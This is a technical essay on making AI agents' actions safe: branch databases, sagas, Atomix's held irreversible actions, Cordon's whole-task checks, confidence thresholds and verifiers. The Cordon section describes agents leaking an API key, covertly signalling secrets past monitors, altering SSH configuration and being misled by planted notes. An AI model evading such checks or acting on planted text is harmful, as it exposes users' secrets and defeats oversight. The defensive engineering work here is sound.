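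The agent's own program can also be out of sync with the database. *Agentic Data Environments*, by Ang and colleagues, describes a Python process that still has the old table structure in memory after the database has switched branches. Starting a new process for each branch avoids this.

Without a merge, one option is to replace production with the finished branch. Neon's *Promote from dev to prod without conflict* describes this method and warns that it loses any writes made to production after the branch was created. The shop would lose four hours of orders from its live database, although Neon keeps the old version as a backup. Promoting an anonymised branch would also replace the customers' real details with fake ones.

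Copying only the changed rows is risky too. If a customer updated her address at noon, copying her whole row from the branch would restore the old address. Neon's *Move changes from a branch to production* leaves such conflicts to the user and recommends migrations for changes to table structures. For the loyalty tiers, the agent could deliver this script, with an invented threshold:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customer ADD COLUMN tier text;

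UPDATE customer
SET tier = CASE WHEN c_ytd_payment >= 1000
                THEN 'gold' ELSE 'standard' END;
```

The script calculates the tiers from production's current payments, so it includes purchases made since 10:00, and it changes no other column. Before the script runs on production, a fixed program can open a fresh branch from production, run the script there and repeat the checks on data that is minutes old instead of hours old.

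Even a successful test on a fresh branch can miss delays caused by locking, because no customers are using the branch. On a large table, the `UPDATE` may lock rows for several minutes, and customers who try to change their details during that time must wait. Updating a few thousand rows at a time shortens the waits, but the shop must then handle customers who do not have a tier yet.

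## Hold back actions that cannot be undone

Suppose the agent that assigns loyalty tiers also emails a voucher to every new gold customer. If its threshold turns out to be wrong, the shop can restore the old tiers, but the vouchers are already in people's inboxes.

Rollback can cause new damage. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the agent's memory so that it can resume after a crash. If the agent emails the vouchers, crashes and resumes from an earlier checkpoint, it has no record of the emails and may send them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, lists such duplicates as a typical failure. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism.

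### Sagas and compensation

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, dealt with database transactions that last for hours or days. An ordinary transaction typically locks its data until it ends. A customer who books seats on five flights, and pauses to think after each one, would therefore keep everyone else from booking those flights. Garcia-Molina and Salem split the long transaction into short ones that take effect immediately, and they pair each short transaction Tᵢ with a compensation Cᵢ. They call the whole sequence a saga. If Tᵢ reserves a seat, Cᵢ cancels the reservation. The system guarantees that one of these sequences runs:

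```
T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁     for some j with 0 ≤ j < n
```

The customer gets all five seats, or the system cancels the seats it has reserved, starting with the latest.

A compensation reverses the saga's own change rather than restoring the old value. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, the saga adds one, and another customer adds one more, which makes 42. The compensation must subtract one, leaving 41. If it wrote back the original 40, it would erase the other customer's reservation.

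Other people may also have acted on the result before it is undone. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have caused the shop to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. Whether to cancel the order is a business decision. Compensation guarantees only that the data ends up consistent, and it can still differ from what it would have been without the sale.

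Compensations can fail too. If the cancellation code has a bug, the saga can neither finish nor cancel itself. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing a second version of the code or having a programmer repair it by hand. The same problem can occur when an agent has permission to make bookings but not to cancel them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) avoids this by treating permission for an action as permission for its compensation.

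Some actions have no good compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, but they concede that it may be impossible to compensate for firing a missile. A second letter also does little to help if the first gave a customer's address to a stranger.

### Early versions for language models

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people can judge the result of an action more easily than they can judge proposed code, so their system lets the agent act first and then offers an undo. For calls to outside services, a language model can write the reverse call, such as one that deletes a Slack message, but the reversal is not guaranteed to work. The system records whether each reversal worked, so the model should get a given one wrong at most once, though a single failure can still do serious damage. Developers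 can instead supply a list of reversals they trust and restrict the agent to those actions. A sent email cannot be undone, so GoEX can only limit the damage, which it does by withholding credentials the request does not need.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. In its travel example, the system pairs each flight, hotel and train booking with its cancellation and records which bookings depend on which. If a flight falls through, the system cancels the bookings that depend on that flight. The tests used planning problems, such as rescheduling a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, so they don't show how well cancellation works with real providers. Commercial tools now support sagas too. The documentation for Restate, a platform for long-running programs, includes an agent that books a business trip and runs compensations when a step fails.

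All these systems repair an action after it has happened. An email has to wait until the rest of the task has succeeded.

### Effect classes

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that combines compensation with waiting. It places an adapter, a short piece of code, around each tool. The adapter declares which resources a call touches, how to cancel the call if that is possible, and which class its effect belongs to:

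| Class | Example | During the task | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Hotel reservation | Runs immediately | Stands as final | Atomix cancels it |
| **Bufferable** | Writing a local file | Atomix holds it | Atomix performs it | Atomix discards it |
| **Irreversible** | Email, bank transfer | Atomix holds it | Atomix performs it | Atomix discards it |

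When Atomix holds a call, the agent receives only confirmation that the call is queued. If the agent needs the real result, such as the receipt number of a transfer, it has to continue in a second transaction after the first has settled.

Irreversible actions match what Gray called "real" actions, but people differ on which actions count as irreversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself. By that standard, a hotel reservation is irreversible because the hotel has to accept the cancellation.

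An action's class can also change over time. A hotel booking with free cancellation until 18:00 is easy to cancel at 17:00 but not at 19:00. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the labels on existing tools don't specify how to reverse an action, who may do so, what it costs or how long it remains possible. *POLAR* (2026) replaces fixed classes with a graded score and shows the cost of each action before the agent takes it.

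When it is unclear whether an action can be undone, labeling it "irreversible" is safer, but holding it back can cause it to fail. If Atomix delays a hotel reservation until the whole trip is ready, someone else may take the room.

Atomix has an optional fourth class for services that recognise a repeated request by its idempotency key, a unique label sent with each request. Some payment services work this way. The key prevents the agent from paying twice, but payments in this class run immediately, so a payment can still go to the wrong person. If that is a concern, the payment belongs in the irreversible class.

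### From tool call to settlement

The orchestrator, an ordinary program that runs the agents, decides which calls belong to one transaction. The transaction then goes through these steps:

1. Atomix opens the transaction and gives it a number, called an epoch, that marks its place in the order of work.
2. The agent calls its tools. The adapters record everything that the calls read or change, run the reversible calls and hold the others.
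3. When every call has returned, the orchestrator seals the transaction. If another read or effect arrives after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
4. Atomix waits until all earlier work on the same resources has finished.
5. It checks whether anything the transaction read has changed since. It can also run a check on whether the content of the actions is acceptable, if someone has supplied one.
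6. If the checks pass, the transaction settles. Atomix performs the held calls and treats the reversible ones as final. Otherwise it discards the held calls and cancels the reversible ones in reverse order.

The waiting in step 4 follows a rule. A transaction T may settle only when

```
frontier(r) ≥ e(T)     for every resource r that T touched
```

Here r is a resource such as one hotel booking, and e(T) is the highest epoch among T's recorded reads and effects. In simple cases, e(T) is T's own number. frontier(r) marks how far work on r has progressed. The orchestrator may raise frontier(r) to n only after every transaction numbered below n that touches r has settled or aborted.

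Suppose transaction 8 has touched a hotel booking and a car booking. The car's frontier is 8, but the hotel's is 6 because transaction 6 is still working on the hotel booking, so transaction 8 has to wait. If transaction 7 doesn't touch the hotel booking, the orchestrator can raise the hotel's frontier to 8 once transaction 6 finishes. Transaction 8 doesn't have to wait for itself, because the frontier depends only on lower-numbered transactions.

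Each resource has its own frontier, so a stuck hotel booking does not delay an agent working on a different trip. The language model is not involved in these decisions.

### A travel booking that succeeds or fails

Mohammadi and colleagues use the example of an agent that books a hotel, a car and a flight and then emails a confirmation. Suppose the agent calls the email tool while the airline is still processing the flight:

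| Event | If the flight succeeds | If the flight fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books a hotel and a car | Both providers confirm | Both providers confirm |
| The agent requests a flight | The airline starts processing it | The airline starts processing it |
| The agent calls the email tool | Atomix holds the email | Atomix holds the email |
| The airline answers | It confirms the seat | It has no seats left |
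| The transaction ends | The bookings stand, and Atomix sends the email | Atomix cancels the car and the hotel and discards the email |

With a saga, the email confirming the trip would already have gone out when the airline refused. Atomix prevents that, but it cannot hide the reservations from the hotel and car company, which see a booking followed by a cancellation. If the hotel charges a fee, Atomix marks the transaction as unresolved so a person can deal with it.

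### When a second agent changes the booking

Now suppose the trip exists and two agents are working on it. Transaction 7 moves the hotel stay from 10 June to 12 June. Transaction 8 arranges a driver for the day of arrival and emails the traveller the details. Atomix keeps a version number for each resource and raises it whenever a change to the resource settles.

| Event | Hotel frontier | Hotel version |
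|---|---|---|
| Both agents read the booking, which starts on 10 June | 7 | 1 |
| Transaction 8 books a driver for 10 June, and Atomix holds its email | 7 | 1 |
| Transaction 8 is ready but has to wait, because 7 is less than 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Transaction 7 moves the stay to 12 June and settles | 8 | 2 |
| Transaction 8 reaches its turn, but it read version 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Atomix cancels the driver, discards the email and schedules a retry | 9 | 2 |

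Transaction 8 has a *stale read*, meaning it relied on data that has since changed. The frontier rule alone would have made transaction 8 wait its turn and then let it send the wrong date. On the retry, the agent reads 12 June and books the driver for that day.

### Locks and optimistic checks

Locks and optimistic checks are older database methods for keeping concurrent tasks from interfering with each other. A lock on each tool call protects a booking only while the call runs, so the booking can still change between an agent's read and its later write. A lock on the whole task prevents this, but everyone else has to wait while the model generates its next step. An optimistic check lets all agents proceed and rejects a write if the data has changed since the agent read it.

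Mohammadi and colleagues compared these methods on orders in an online shop. Four simulated agents worked on the same orders, with some cancelling an order while others changed its address. The table shows averages over 100 runs, with the waiting time measured again for agents that worked on different orders:

| Method | Conflicting changes per run | Wait, same order | Wait, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
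| **Atomix** | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| **Optimistic check** | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| **Lock on the whole task** | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
| **Lock on each call** | 4.9 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| **No protection** | 5.0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Locking each call barely helped. Without its check for stale reads, Atomix did no better, with 4.9 conflicts per run. With a single frontier for all resources instead of separate ones, conflicts stayed at zero but the wait rose to 113 milliseconds. With 64 agents, the wait rose to 2.4 seconds per task, even though the agents worked on different orders.

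Atomix and the optimistic check look equally good in the table. Mohammadi and colleagues count the optimistic check's rejected writes as a disadvantage. When GPT-4o-mini did the planning, it had 3 rejected writes per run with four agents and 7 with eight. But Atomix also throws away and repeats work that relied on a stale read, so counting only rejected writes probably overstates the difference in wasted work. Atomix's waiting time is not always zero either. In a later test with GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 for the lock on the whole task.

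The clearer advantage over an optimistic check is with emails, because the check can reject an outdated change to an order but cannot hold back an email about that change.

### Tests with failing tools

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested how well the methods handle failing tools, how many emails they send by mistake, and how they perform when several problems occur together. The researchers built simplified versions of the competing methods for these tests, so the results don't measure any commercial product.

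| Method | Tasks completed cleanly | Invalid emails sent, of 500 | Clean runs in the combined test, 10% / 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomix** | 57% | 0 | 84% / 65% |
| **Checkpoint replay** | 53% | 200 | 63% / 25% |
| **Try-confirm-cancel** | 3% | 0 | 79% / 63% |
| **Lock with an undo log** | 3% | 0 | 70% / 24% |
| **Saga** | 7% | 400 | 68% / 24% |
| **Optimistic check** | 7% | Not tested | 82% / 62% |
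| **Lock on the whole task** | Not tested | Not tested | 81% / 62% |
| **No protection** | 0% | 500 | 67% / 17% |

Checkpoint replay restores the workflow's saved state and runs the calls again. With try-confirm-cancel, each tool has separate operations to make a reservation, finalize it and release it.

For the first column, GPT-4.1 handled 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark set in an online shop, and each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. A task counted as clean only if the agent solved it without leaving behind duplicates or half-finished changes. Atomix completed 17 tasks and checkpoint replay 16, a statistical tie. Without faults, both completed 6 of 10, so the faults lowered their completion rates only slightly.

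The hardest fault to handle was a lost reply, where the tool has acted but the agent receives an error. If the agent tries again, it may repeat the action. When lost replies were the only fault, at a rate of 10%, Atomix completed 63% of the tasks cleanly, checkpoint replay 57%, and the others between 20% and 43%.

The large gap in the first column depends heavily on the test conditions. The researchers chose a fault rate of 30% of calls as a stress test, and most real services would produce far fewer faults. When faults came in bursts and affected about 12% of calls, Atomix completed 67% of the tasks and an agent with no protection completed 60%. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the lock with an undo log reached 48% at the 30% fault rate, fairly close to Atomix's 57%, but that test used only ten different tasks.

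### Tests with emails and several problems at once

In each trial of the email test, the task failed after the agent had called the email tool, for one of five reasons: a tool broke, a call timed out, data the agent had read became outdated, a final check rejected the task, or the system chose another plan it was trying in parallel. The test ran 100 trials for each reason, so there were 500 emails that should not have gone out.

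The saga sent 400 of these emails. In four of the five situations, it sent the email before the failure, and no compensation could recall it. Checkpoint replay sent 200 because it repeated calls after tool failures and timeouts. Atomix, try-confirm-cancel and the lock with an undo log sent none. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks, so none of them got its result by blocking every email.

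The result of zero follows from Atomix's design, since an email cannot go out while it is held, so the test mainly confirms that the prototype works as intended under these five kinds of failure. The two methods that tied with Atomix needed more code for each tool, about 50 lines for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the lock with an undo log, compared with 17 for Atomix. The extra code matters for a company with hundreds of tools, but not much for one with five.

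In the combined test, four agents competed for two orders, the tools had faults, and the final confirmation was irreversible. A run was clean if it had no conflicting or outdated changes and no mistaken or duplicate confirmations. Atomix had the highest rate of clean runs, but it was statistically tied with the optimistic check, the lock on the whole task and try-confirm-cancel. In a smaller version with GPT-4o-mini, try-confirm-cancel had 28 clean runs out of 30 and Atomix had 27.

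At least one older method matched Atomix in each test, so its main advantage is that it did well in all of them with little code per tool. A team that already uses try-confirm-cancel for its important tools has little reason to switch. The software itself adds only about 8 microseconds of delay per call.

### What the adapters have to get right

Atomix's trusted base includes the adapters and the orchestrator. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced mistakes into both on purpose and ran 200 trials of each:

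| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| An adapter names a resource too broadly | No errors, but agents wait more often |
| An adapter names a resource too narrowly | 66 conflicts |
| An adapter gives an action the wrong class | 17 irreversible actions leaked |
| An adapter has no cancellation code | 35 actions leaked, with an alert |
| The orchestrator raises a frontier too early | All 200 transactions settled out of order |
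| The orchestrator never raises a frontier | All 200 transactions stayed blocked |

A developer might classify email as reversible because the company's mail program has a "recall" button. Atomix would then send every email immediately, even though the recall doesn't work for outside recipients. When the researchers misclassified email in the test with 500 invalid emails, 300 went out.

A name that is too narrow is harder to spot. Suppose the adapter for the driver records only the driver's booking and not the hotel dates the agent relied on. Atomix then does not connect the two transactions, and the traveller gets an email with the wrong date. Different names for the same thing have a similar effect. When the researchers compared names as plain text, they missed 12 of 28 conflicts. Atomix's own comparison, which first converts names to a standard form, found all 28.

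Atomix also can't control calls that don't go through an adapter. An agent that can run Python with an open network connection can send an email directly, perhaps just because the email tool returned an error, so the sandbox has to block such calls.

The prototype runs as a single process on one machine. In tests that killed the process at various moments, it never performed an action twice, but an action was lost if the process was killed before running it. Running agents on many servers would require a shared record of frontiers and effects, which Mohammadi and colleagues outline but have not built.

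### Two irreversible actions in one task

Suppose an agent has to pay two suppliers, and the payments make sense only together. Atomix holds both transfers until the transaction is allowed to settle, then makes them one after the other. If the first succeeds but the second bank keeps refusing, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops with the task half done and records which transfer went through.

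Software that only calls the two banks cannot make the transfers atomic. Both banks would have to let it reserve a transfer and confirm it later, as in try-confirm-cancel. Most web services and email servers don't offer this. Sagas and optimistic checks have the same limit.

Careful ordering can make a partial settlement less harmful. Atomix performs held actions in the order it recorded them. If a task makes a payment and sends an email announcing it, the payment should come first. A failure between the two then leaves a payment without an email, which is easier to fix than an email about a payment that never happened.

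### Holding back the taxi pipeline's emails

A data pipeline can get much of this protection without Atomix. The taxi pipeline can write its emails about the daily totals as rows in an extra table on its temporary branch, instead of sending them. A separate program reads that table in production and sends the emails it finds there. If the run fails, the rows never reach production, so nobody gets an email. Software engineers call this design a transactional outbox, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe it as the closest equivalent to their method in current production systems.

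The sending program has to record which emails it has sent. If it crashes after sending one but before recording it, it will send that email again unless the mail service recognises the idempotency key. The pipeline's own code doesn't need a network connection or a mail password.

The outbox holds emails only until the merge. If the run succeeds with doubled fares and the verifier accepts them, the emails go out with the wrong totals. Waiting an hour after the merge to send them would give people some time to notice the error and delete the rows, and the delay would hardly matter for a daily summary.

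## Check a whole task before its effects are released

Holding back a message gives the platform time to check it, but the platform may not be able to detect a problem from the message alone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a system of the same name, gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads application logs that happen to contain an API key, runs a command that summarises the errors, writes a note on how to fix the fault and posts the summary to the on-call team's Slack channel. Each call is reasonable on its own, because the agent needs the logs, such commands are routine and the team expects a message. But if the summary quotes an error line that contains the key, the agent has exposed the key to everyone in the channel.

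A permission rule for each tool would allow all four calls. A filter that scans outgoing messages for keys would catch this key in its usual format, but could miss it if the command had encoded the text or the agent had split the key across two messages.

### Two histories that look the same

Chen and colleagues give a general reason why such checks fail:

1. A checker receives only part of a task's history. A rule for the Slack tool, for instance, receives the channel and the text.
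2. Suppose the agent posts "Reference: 7f3a9c" in two different tasks. In one, the code is a public ticket number. In the other, it is a password from the logs.
3. The rule receives the same channel and text both times, so it makes the same decision.
4. It therefore either blocks a harmless message or lets a password out.

Let π(H) be the part of a history H that the checker receives. If π(H) = π(H′) for a bad history H and a good history H′, no checker can tell them apart without receiving more of the history.

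*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor that records only whether a program has read a file, and stops the program if it then tries to send a message. That record would be enough to prevent the leak, but the monitor would also block every useful message about the outage. To allow the ticket number and block the password, the checker has to track where the code came from.

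Schneider also shows that no monitor that checks runs one at a time can exactly enforce a ban on information leaks. For example, an agent might post "all clear" if the key begins with A and "still investigating" otherwise. A reader who knows this rule learns the key's first letter from "all clear", even though the words themselves contain no secret. Whether the message leaks anything depends on what the agent would have posted with a different key, which isn't in the record of this run. Such a monitor can enforce only a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless runs.

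### How Cordon handles the log task

Cordon runs between the agent and its tools and treats the whole task as one transaction. It applies file changes to a shadow copy, where the agent can read them but other programs cannot. It queues outgoing actions. It also keeps a lineage graph, which records how each result derives from earlier ones.

| The agent's call | What Cordon does | What it adds to the graph |
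|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Returns the text | The log, marked as containing a secret |
| Summarise the errors | Runs the command in a copy of the workspace | The summary, derived from the log |
| Write the note | Changes the shadow copy | The note, derived from the summary |
| Post to Slack | Queues the message | The message, derived from the summary |

When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the changed files, the queue and the graph together. One rule forbids any path from a secret to a destination that isn't authorized to receive it. In this example, such a path runs from the log through the summary to the message, so Cordon rejects the task or asks a person about that message. If Cordon rejects the task, it discards both the note and the message. If the task passes, Cordon moves the changed files into the real workspace in one step and then releases the queued actions.

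Other rules stop untrusted input from justifying changes to sensitive files, and limit each human approval to one action, one destination and a set period.

Cordon's queue lets it hold an action and release it later, whereas Schneider's monitor can only stop the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can also suppress an action and insert it later. To be transparent, such a monitor must leave the meaning of every acceptable run unchanged. It can usually delay a Slack message by a minute and still meet this requirement, but it cannot do so if it delays a call whose answer the agent needs for its next step.

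### Forty-five risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that lead an agent to do something harmful over several steps. All 45 violations went through without protection, and Cordon stopped all of them. Adapters modelled on existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandbox policies and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage.

In one workflow, an agent investigating a checkout problem runs a helper command that seems routine but also adds a line to an SSH configuration file. Cordon ran the command on a copy, found the changed file and blocked the change. In another, a cleanup command deletes many files, all inside the agent's own workspace. Cordon blocked the deletion because the number of files exceeded a limit.

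The researchers designed the workflows themselves by combining nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, and Cordon has rules for those risks. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the prototype enforces its rules, but weak evidence about risks that no rule covers. Each workflow was tested against the adapter for only one kind of defence, so combining defences might have stopped more than 14. For example, a sandbox that allows writing only to the project folder would have blocked the SSH change.

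The results on harmless tasks matter because a system that rejected every task would also have stopped all 45. On a subset of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference Chen and colleagues attribute to normal variation. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, it completed every task with and without Cordon. But these are ordinary tasks. A harder test would pair each risky workflow with a similar harmless version, such as a summary of the same logs that leaves out the key.

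When the test setup approved every request, the 45 workflows produced 45 approval requests, and the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. When the setup rejected risky actions, tasks averaged 23.6 seconds because many ended early. A person who approves requests out of habit would let through the risky actions that Cordon had caught.

In a separate test with scripted failures, Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Git's reset command left a median of 73 differences between files, because it ignores files that Git doesn't track. Adding Git's clean command removed those differences, but 3 of 15 trials still failed because Git did not restore file permissions. The whole sequence of failing, rolling back and resuming took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git, because Cordon does much of the work in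 advance.

Cordon's guarantees cover only actions that go through it and have effects it can detect. If a plugin silently changes a remote service, Cordon can at best record the information it has for a later investigation. Commands also start more slowly in large workspaces, since Cordon copies the files first.

### Following information through a language model

The lineage graph is reliable when ordinary software produces a result, because Cordon can track which files the command received. But the model writes the Slack message and may draw on anything it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls tracking information through a model an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that each output depends on every input. Once the agent has read the log, everything it writes counts as secret, including the message "Checkout works again". Security researchers call this label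 explosion.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how such labels work. A label can list who may read a piece of data, and only people on both lists may read a text derived from two sources. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the log, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the team's wiki, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. The system blocks any message containing that summary from being sent to a channel that includes Dev.

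To avoid label explosion, a system can store sensitive text in a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool but not read. This works when the agent only has to forward a file. An agent that must find the cause of an outage has to read the log, and its context then takes on the log's label. Agents with such protection complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because in practice an unprotected agent also needs a person to approve its important actions, so they count approvals. Their agent, which plans around the labels, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier design.

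A system can also permit exceptions, such as letting a fixed program remove keys from a log and lower the log's label. For the outage task, the simplest solution is to run that program before the agent reads the log. The program then becomes part of the trusted base, and it can still miss a key in an unfamiliar format.

Estimating what influenced the model is less restrictive but also less certain. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor that compares text by meaning, so it can recognise a paraphrased secret. It can also replace a suspicious input with neutral text to test whether the agent would still have made the same call. On 400 scenarios that the researchers built, it found 93.5% of the actual flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. That accuracy is useful for investigating an incident afterwards, but a release check that misses about one flow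 in fifteen can't guarantee that it will catch every leak. Chen and colleagues likewise don't claim to prove that no secret influences what Cordon releases.

### Transaction properties redefined for agents

Cordon controls where information and changes go, but it doesn't check whether the agent's analysis is right. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) includes correctness in the transaction itself. It redefines the four database properties, known by their initials as ACID:

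| Property | In a database | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Atomicity** | All writes take effect or none do | Effects become visible only after the required operations and checks succeed |
| **Consistency** | The data obeys declared rules | The result fits the task and the evidence, even if the agent works differently each time |
| **Isolation** | Transactions don't see each other's unfinished work | Parallel agents don't interfere in ways that make results invalid |
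| **Durability** | A crash cannot lose a completed change | Results, evidence and recovery data outlast the model's context |

The most ambitious change is to consistency. A database can test whether a balance is below zero, but no simple test determines whether an analysis fits the evidence. Sun and colleagues use confidence scores as a substitute. Their agent answers questions about collections of data files in steps. In each step it explores the data, writes and runs code, and then validates the result. The score for a piece of code with *n* tokens (the units of text a model processes) is

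```
confidence = exp( (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n )
```

where pᵢ is the probability that a model assigns to the i-th token. The large models that write the code don't reveal these probabilities, so a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, scores the code instead.

Suppose the agent has to calculate the average taxi fare. It discovers that negative fares are refunds, notes this and writes code that drops them. The small model scores the code with and without the notes. If the notes raise the score from 0.2 to 0.8, they support the code. If they raise it by less than the threshold of 0.50, the agent may have guessed, so it tries again. Execution errors and criticism from a language model can also trigger a retry, and each step allows two retries. The system removes failed attempts from both the workspace and the agent's memory.

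Sun and colleagues report an improvement of 10.6 percentage points over Claude Code on KramaBench, a benchmark of 104 data-science tasks. With Qwen3.5-397B as the underlying model, the score rose from 64.0% to 74.6%. With the stronger GLM-5.2, it rose only from 74.2% to 77.4%, and the cost per task increased from $0.12 to $0.61.

More detailed tests used Qwen and only the benchmark's environmental tasks. The agent scored 90.0%, compared with 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in its workspace and memory. Majority voting over three Claude Code runs scored 75.2% and used more than twice as many tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. None of the tests removed only the confidence check, so its contribution is unknown.

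### What a confidence threshold can promise

Using a confidence score is reasonable here because nobody can write a complete rule for whether an analysis answers a question in plain English, and a signal that catches some errors is better than none. The agent's scores also varied less between runs than Claude Code's. Ordinary software removes failed attempts, so that step can work correctly whatever the model outputs. But the confidence score helps decide which attempts count as failed, so an error with a high score goes through.

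Wrong evidence can produce such an error. If the agent's notes wrongly state that fares are in cents, code that divides them by 100 becomes more probable, and its score rises. An attacker could cause the same error by planting that statement in a file the agent reads.

Confidence also cannot reflect facts that the model has not read. If someone revokes an approval after the agent reads it, the model's input is the same as if the approval were still valid, and so is its confidence. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes with open models of up to 31 billion parameters, which stated their confidence in each proposed action. For the two largest models, confidence separated safe from unsafe actions with an AUROC of 0.49 and 0.53. (A coin toss scores 0.5 on this measure, and perfect separation scores 1.)

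Training can make an agent's confidence a better predictor of success when the model has the relevant facts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), training raised the AUROC of an agent's confidence from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in text games and simulated shopping. However, many failures still get high confidence scores.

A threshold can come with a statistical guarantee if engineers calibrate it on past cases with known outcomes. *Conformal risk control* chooses the loosest threshold for which

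```
(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α
```

Here n is the number of past cases, k is how many errors the threshold would have let through, and α is the acceptable error rate. With 199 cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through at most one past error. With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold can meet that limit. If the next case comes from the same mix as the past cases, the probability that it is an error and gets through is at most α. That assumption fails when an attacker invents a new trick.

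The method also limits how much the agent can do alone. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a lower bound on the share of answers the system must withhold. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and the error limit is 1%, the system must withhold at least 9% of answers, however good the confidence score is.

An agent's overall violation rate can stay within its limit even when the most serious failures get through. In a test in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a threshold kept violations to 2.9% of all fields in the agent's tool calls, below the limit of 10%. Yet it let through every attack on the fields that determine where an action goes, such as the recipient of a payment. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of field fixes this, but only with enough examples of each kind. Credential fields were so rare that the lowest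 error rate the method could certify for them averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues stress that they certify rates, not the safety of an individual call.

Sun and colleagues set their thresholds as fixed numbers without this kind of calibration, so their agent does better on average but has no bound on its errors. Calibration would add a bound, but not a guarantee that holds whatever the model outputs. It is therefore better to use confidence to decide when an agent should try again or ask a person, and explicit conditions to decide what the platform releases.

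Explicit conditions can fail when they omit a hazard or when operations overlap. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a database that checked the declared conditions at the moment of writing allowed no unsafe writes among 3,520 scripted decisions, but it prevented none of the five hazards that nobody had declared. One was deleting a file's record just after another job had started to refer to it. Adding a condition against this worked if the new reference was already complete, but failed in all 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped. The deletion became safe only when both operations had to take the same lock first.

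## Write the check that decides whether a change is accepted

Someone or something has to decide whether the taxi pipeline's new tables move from their branch into production. If the agent decides, nothing protects production from the agent's mistakes. A verifier can decide instead, but it catches only the mistakes that its conditions detect.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee worked on a similar problem in the 1990s. They wanted a computer to run a stranger's code at full speed, without monitoring it, and still be certain that the code was safe. In their method, proof-carrying code, the owner of the computer is the *consumer* and the stranger is the *producer*:

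1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, such as "the program may read only positions 0 to 99 of this list".
2. The producer sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The consumer's software reads the program and derives a formula that must be true if the program is safe. Here, the formula states that 0 ≤ i ≤ 99 whenever the program reads position i.
4. A small checker confirms, line by line, that the proof establishes this formula.
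5. If it does, the consumer runs the program without further checks.

If the program adds up the list in a loop, the proof relies on the loop's index i starting at 0, increasing by 1 and never passing 99. If an attacker changes the loop's limit to 199, the consumer's software derives a different formula, which the old proof doesn't prove. The consumer therefore doesn't have to trust the producer or the network. It mainly has to trust the policy, the software that derives the formula and the checker.

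Writing proofs suits language models because a proof can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does no harm if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

### From a proof to a yes-or-no test

Tagliabue and Greco apply the same division of roles to a lakehouse. The engineer who owns the data is the consumer, and the agent is the producer. The engineer writes a verifier, a function that takes a branch and returns true or false. The agent's branch can go into production only if the verifier returns true. As in the original method, the decision doesn't depend on the agent's explanation of its work.

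But this verifier gives a weaker guarantee because it tests the business meaning of the tables instead of checking a proof. The proof about the loop covers every list the program could receive, while the verifier examines only the tables from one run. When those tables pass, the engineer learns little about how the same code will handle tomorrow's trips.

Business tests also have the opposite default from a proof checker, which rejects any program that comes without a valid proof, even a safe one. They accept any table in which they find no fault, so a wrong table can pass. The engineer can still guarantee only that no table reaches production without passing the listed tests.

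### The self-repair prototype

Tagliabue and Greco's prototype begins with a script that deliberately crashes a pipeline by running it with pandas 2.0 and NumPy 2.0, which are incompatible, to give the agent something to repair.

The agent can use Bauplan's operations as tools to find failed jobs, read their logs, query tables, check their types, create branches and start runs. In a recorded run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent read the logs, examined the state of the lakehouse, created debugging branches from production data, changed the declared packages and reran the pipeline.

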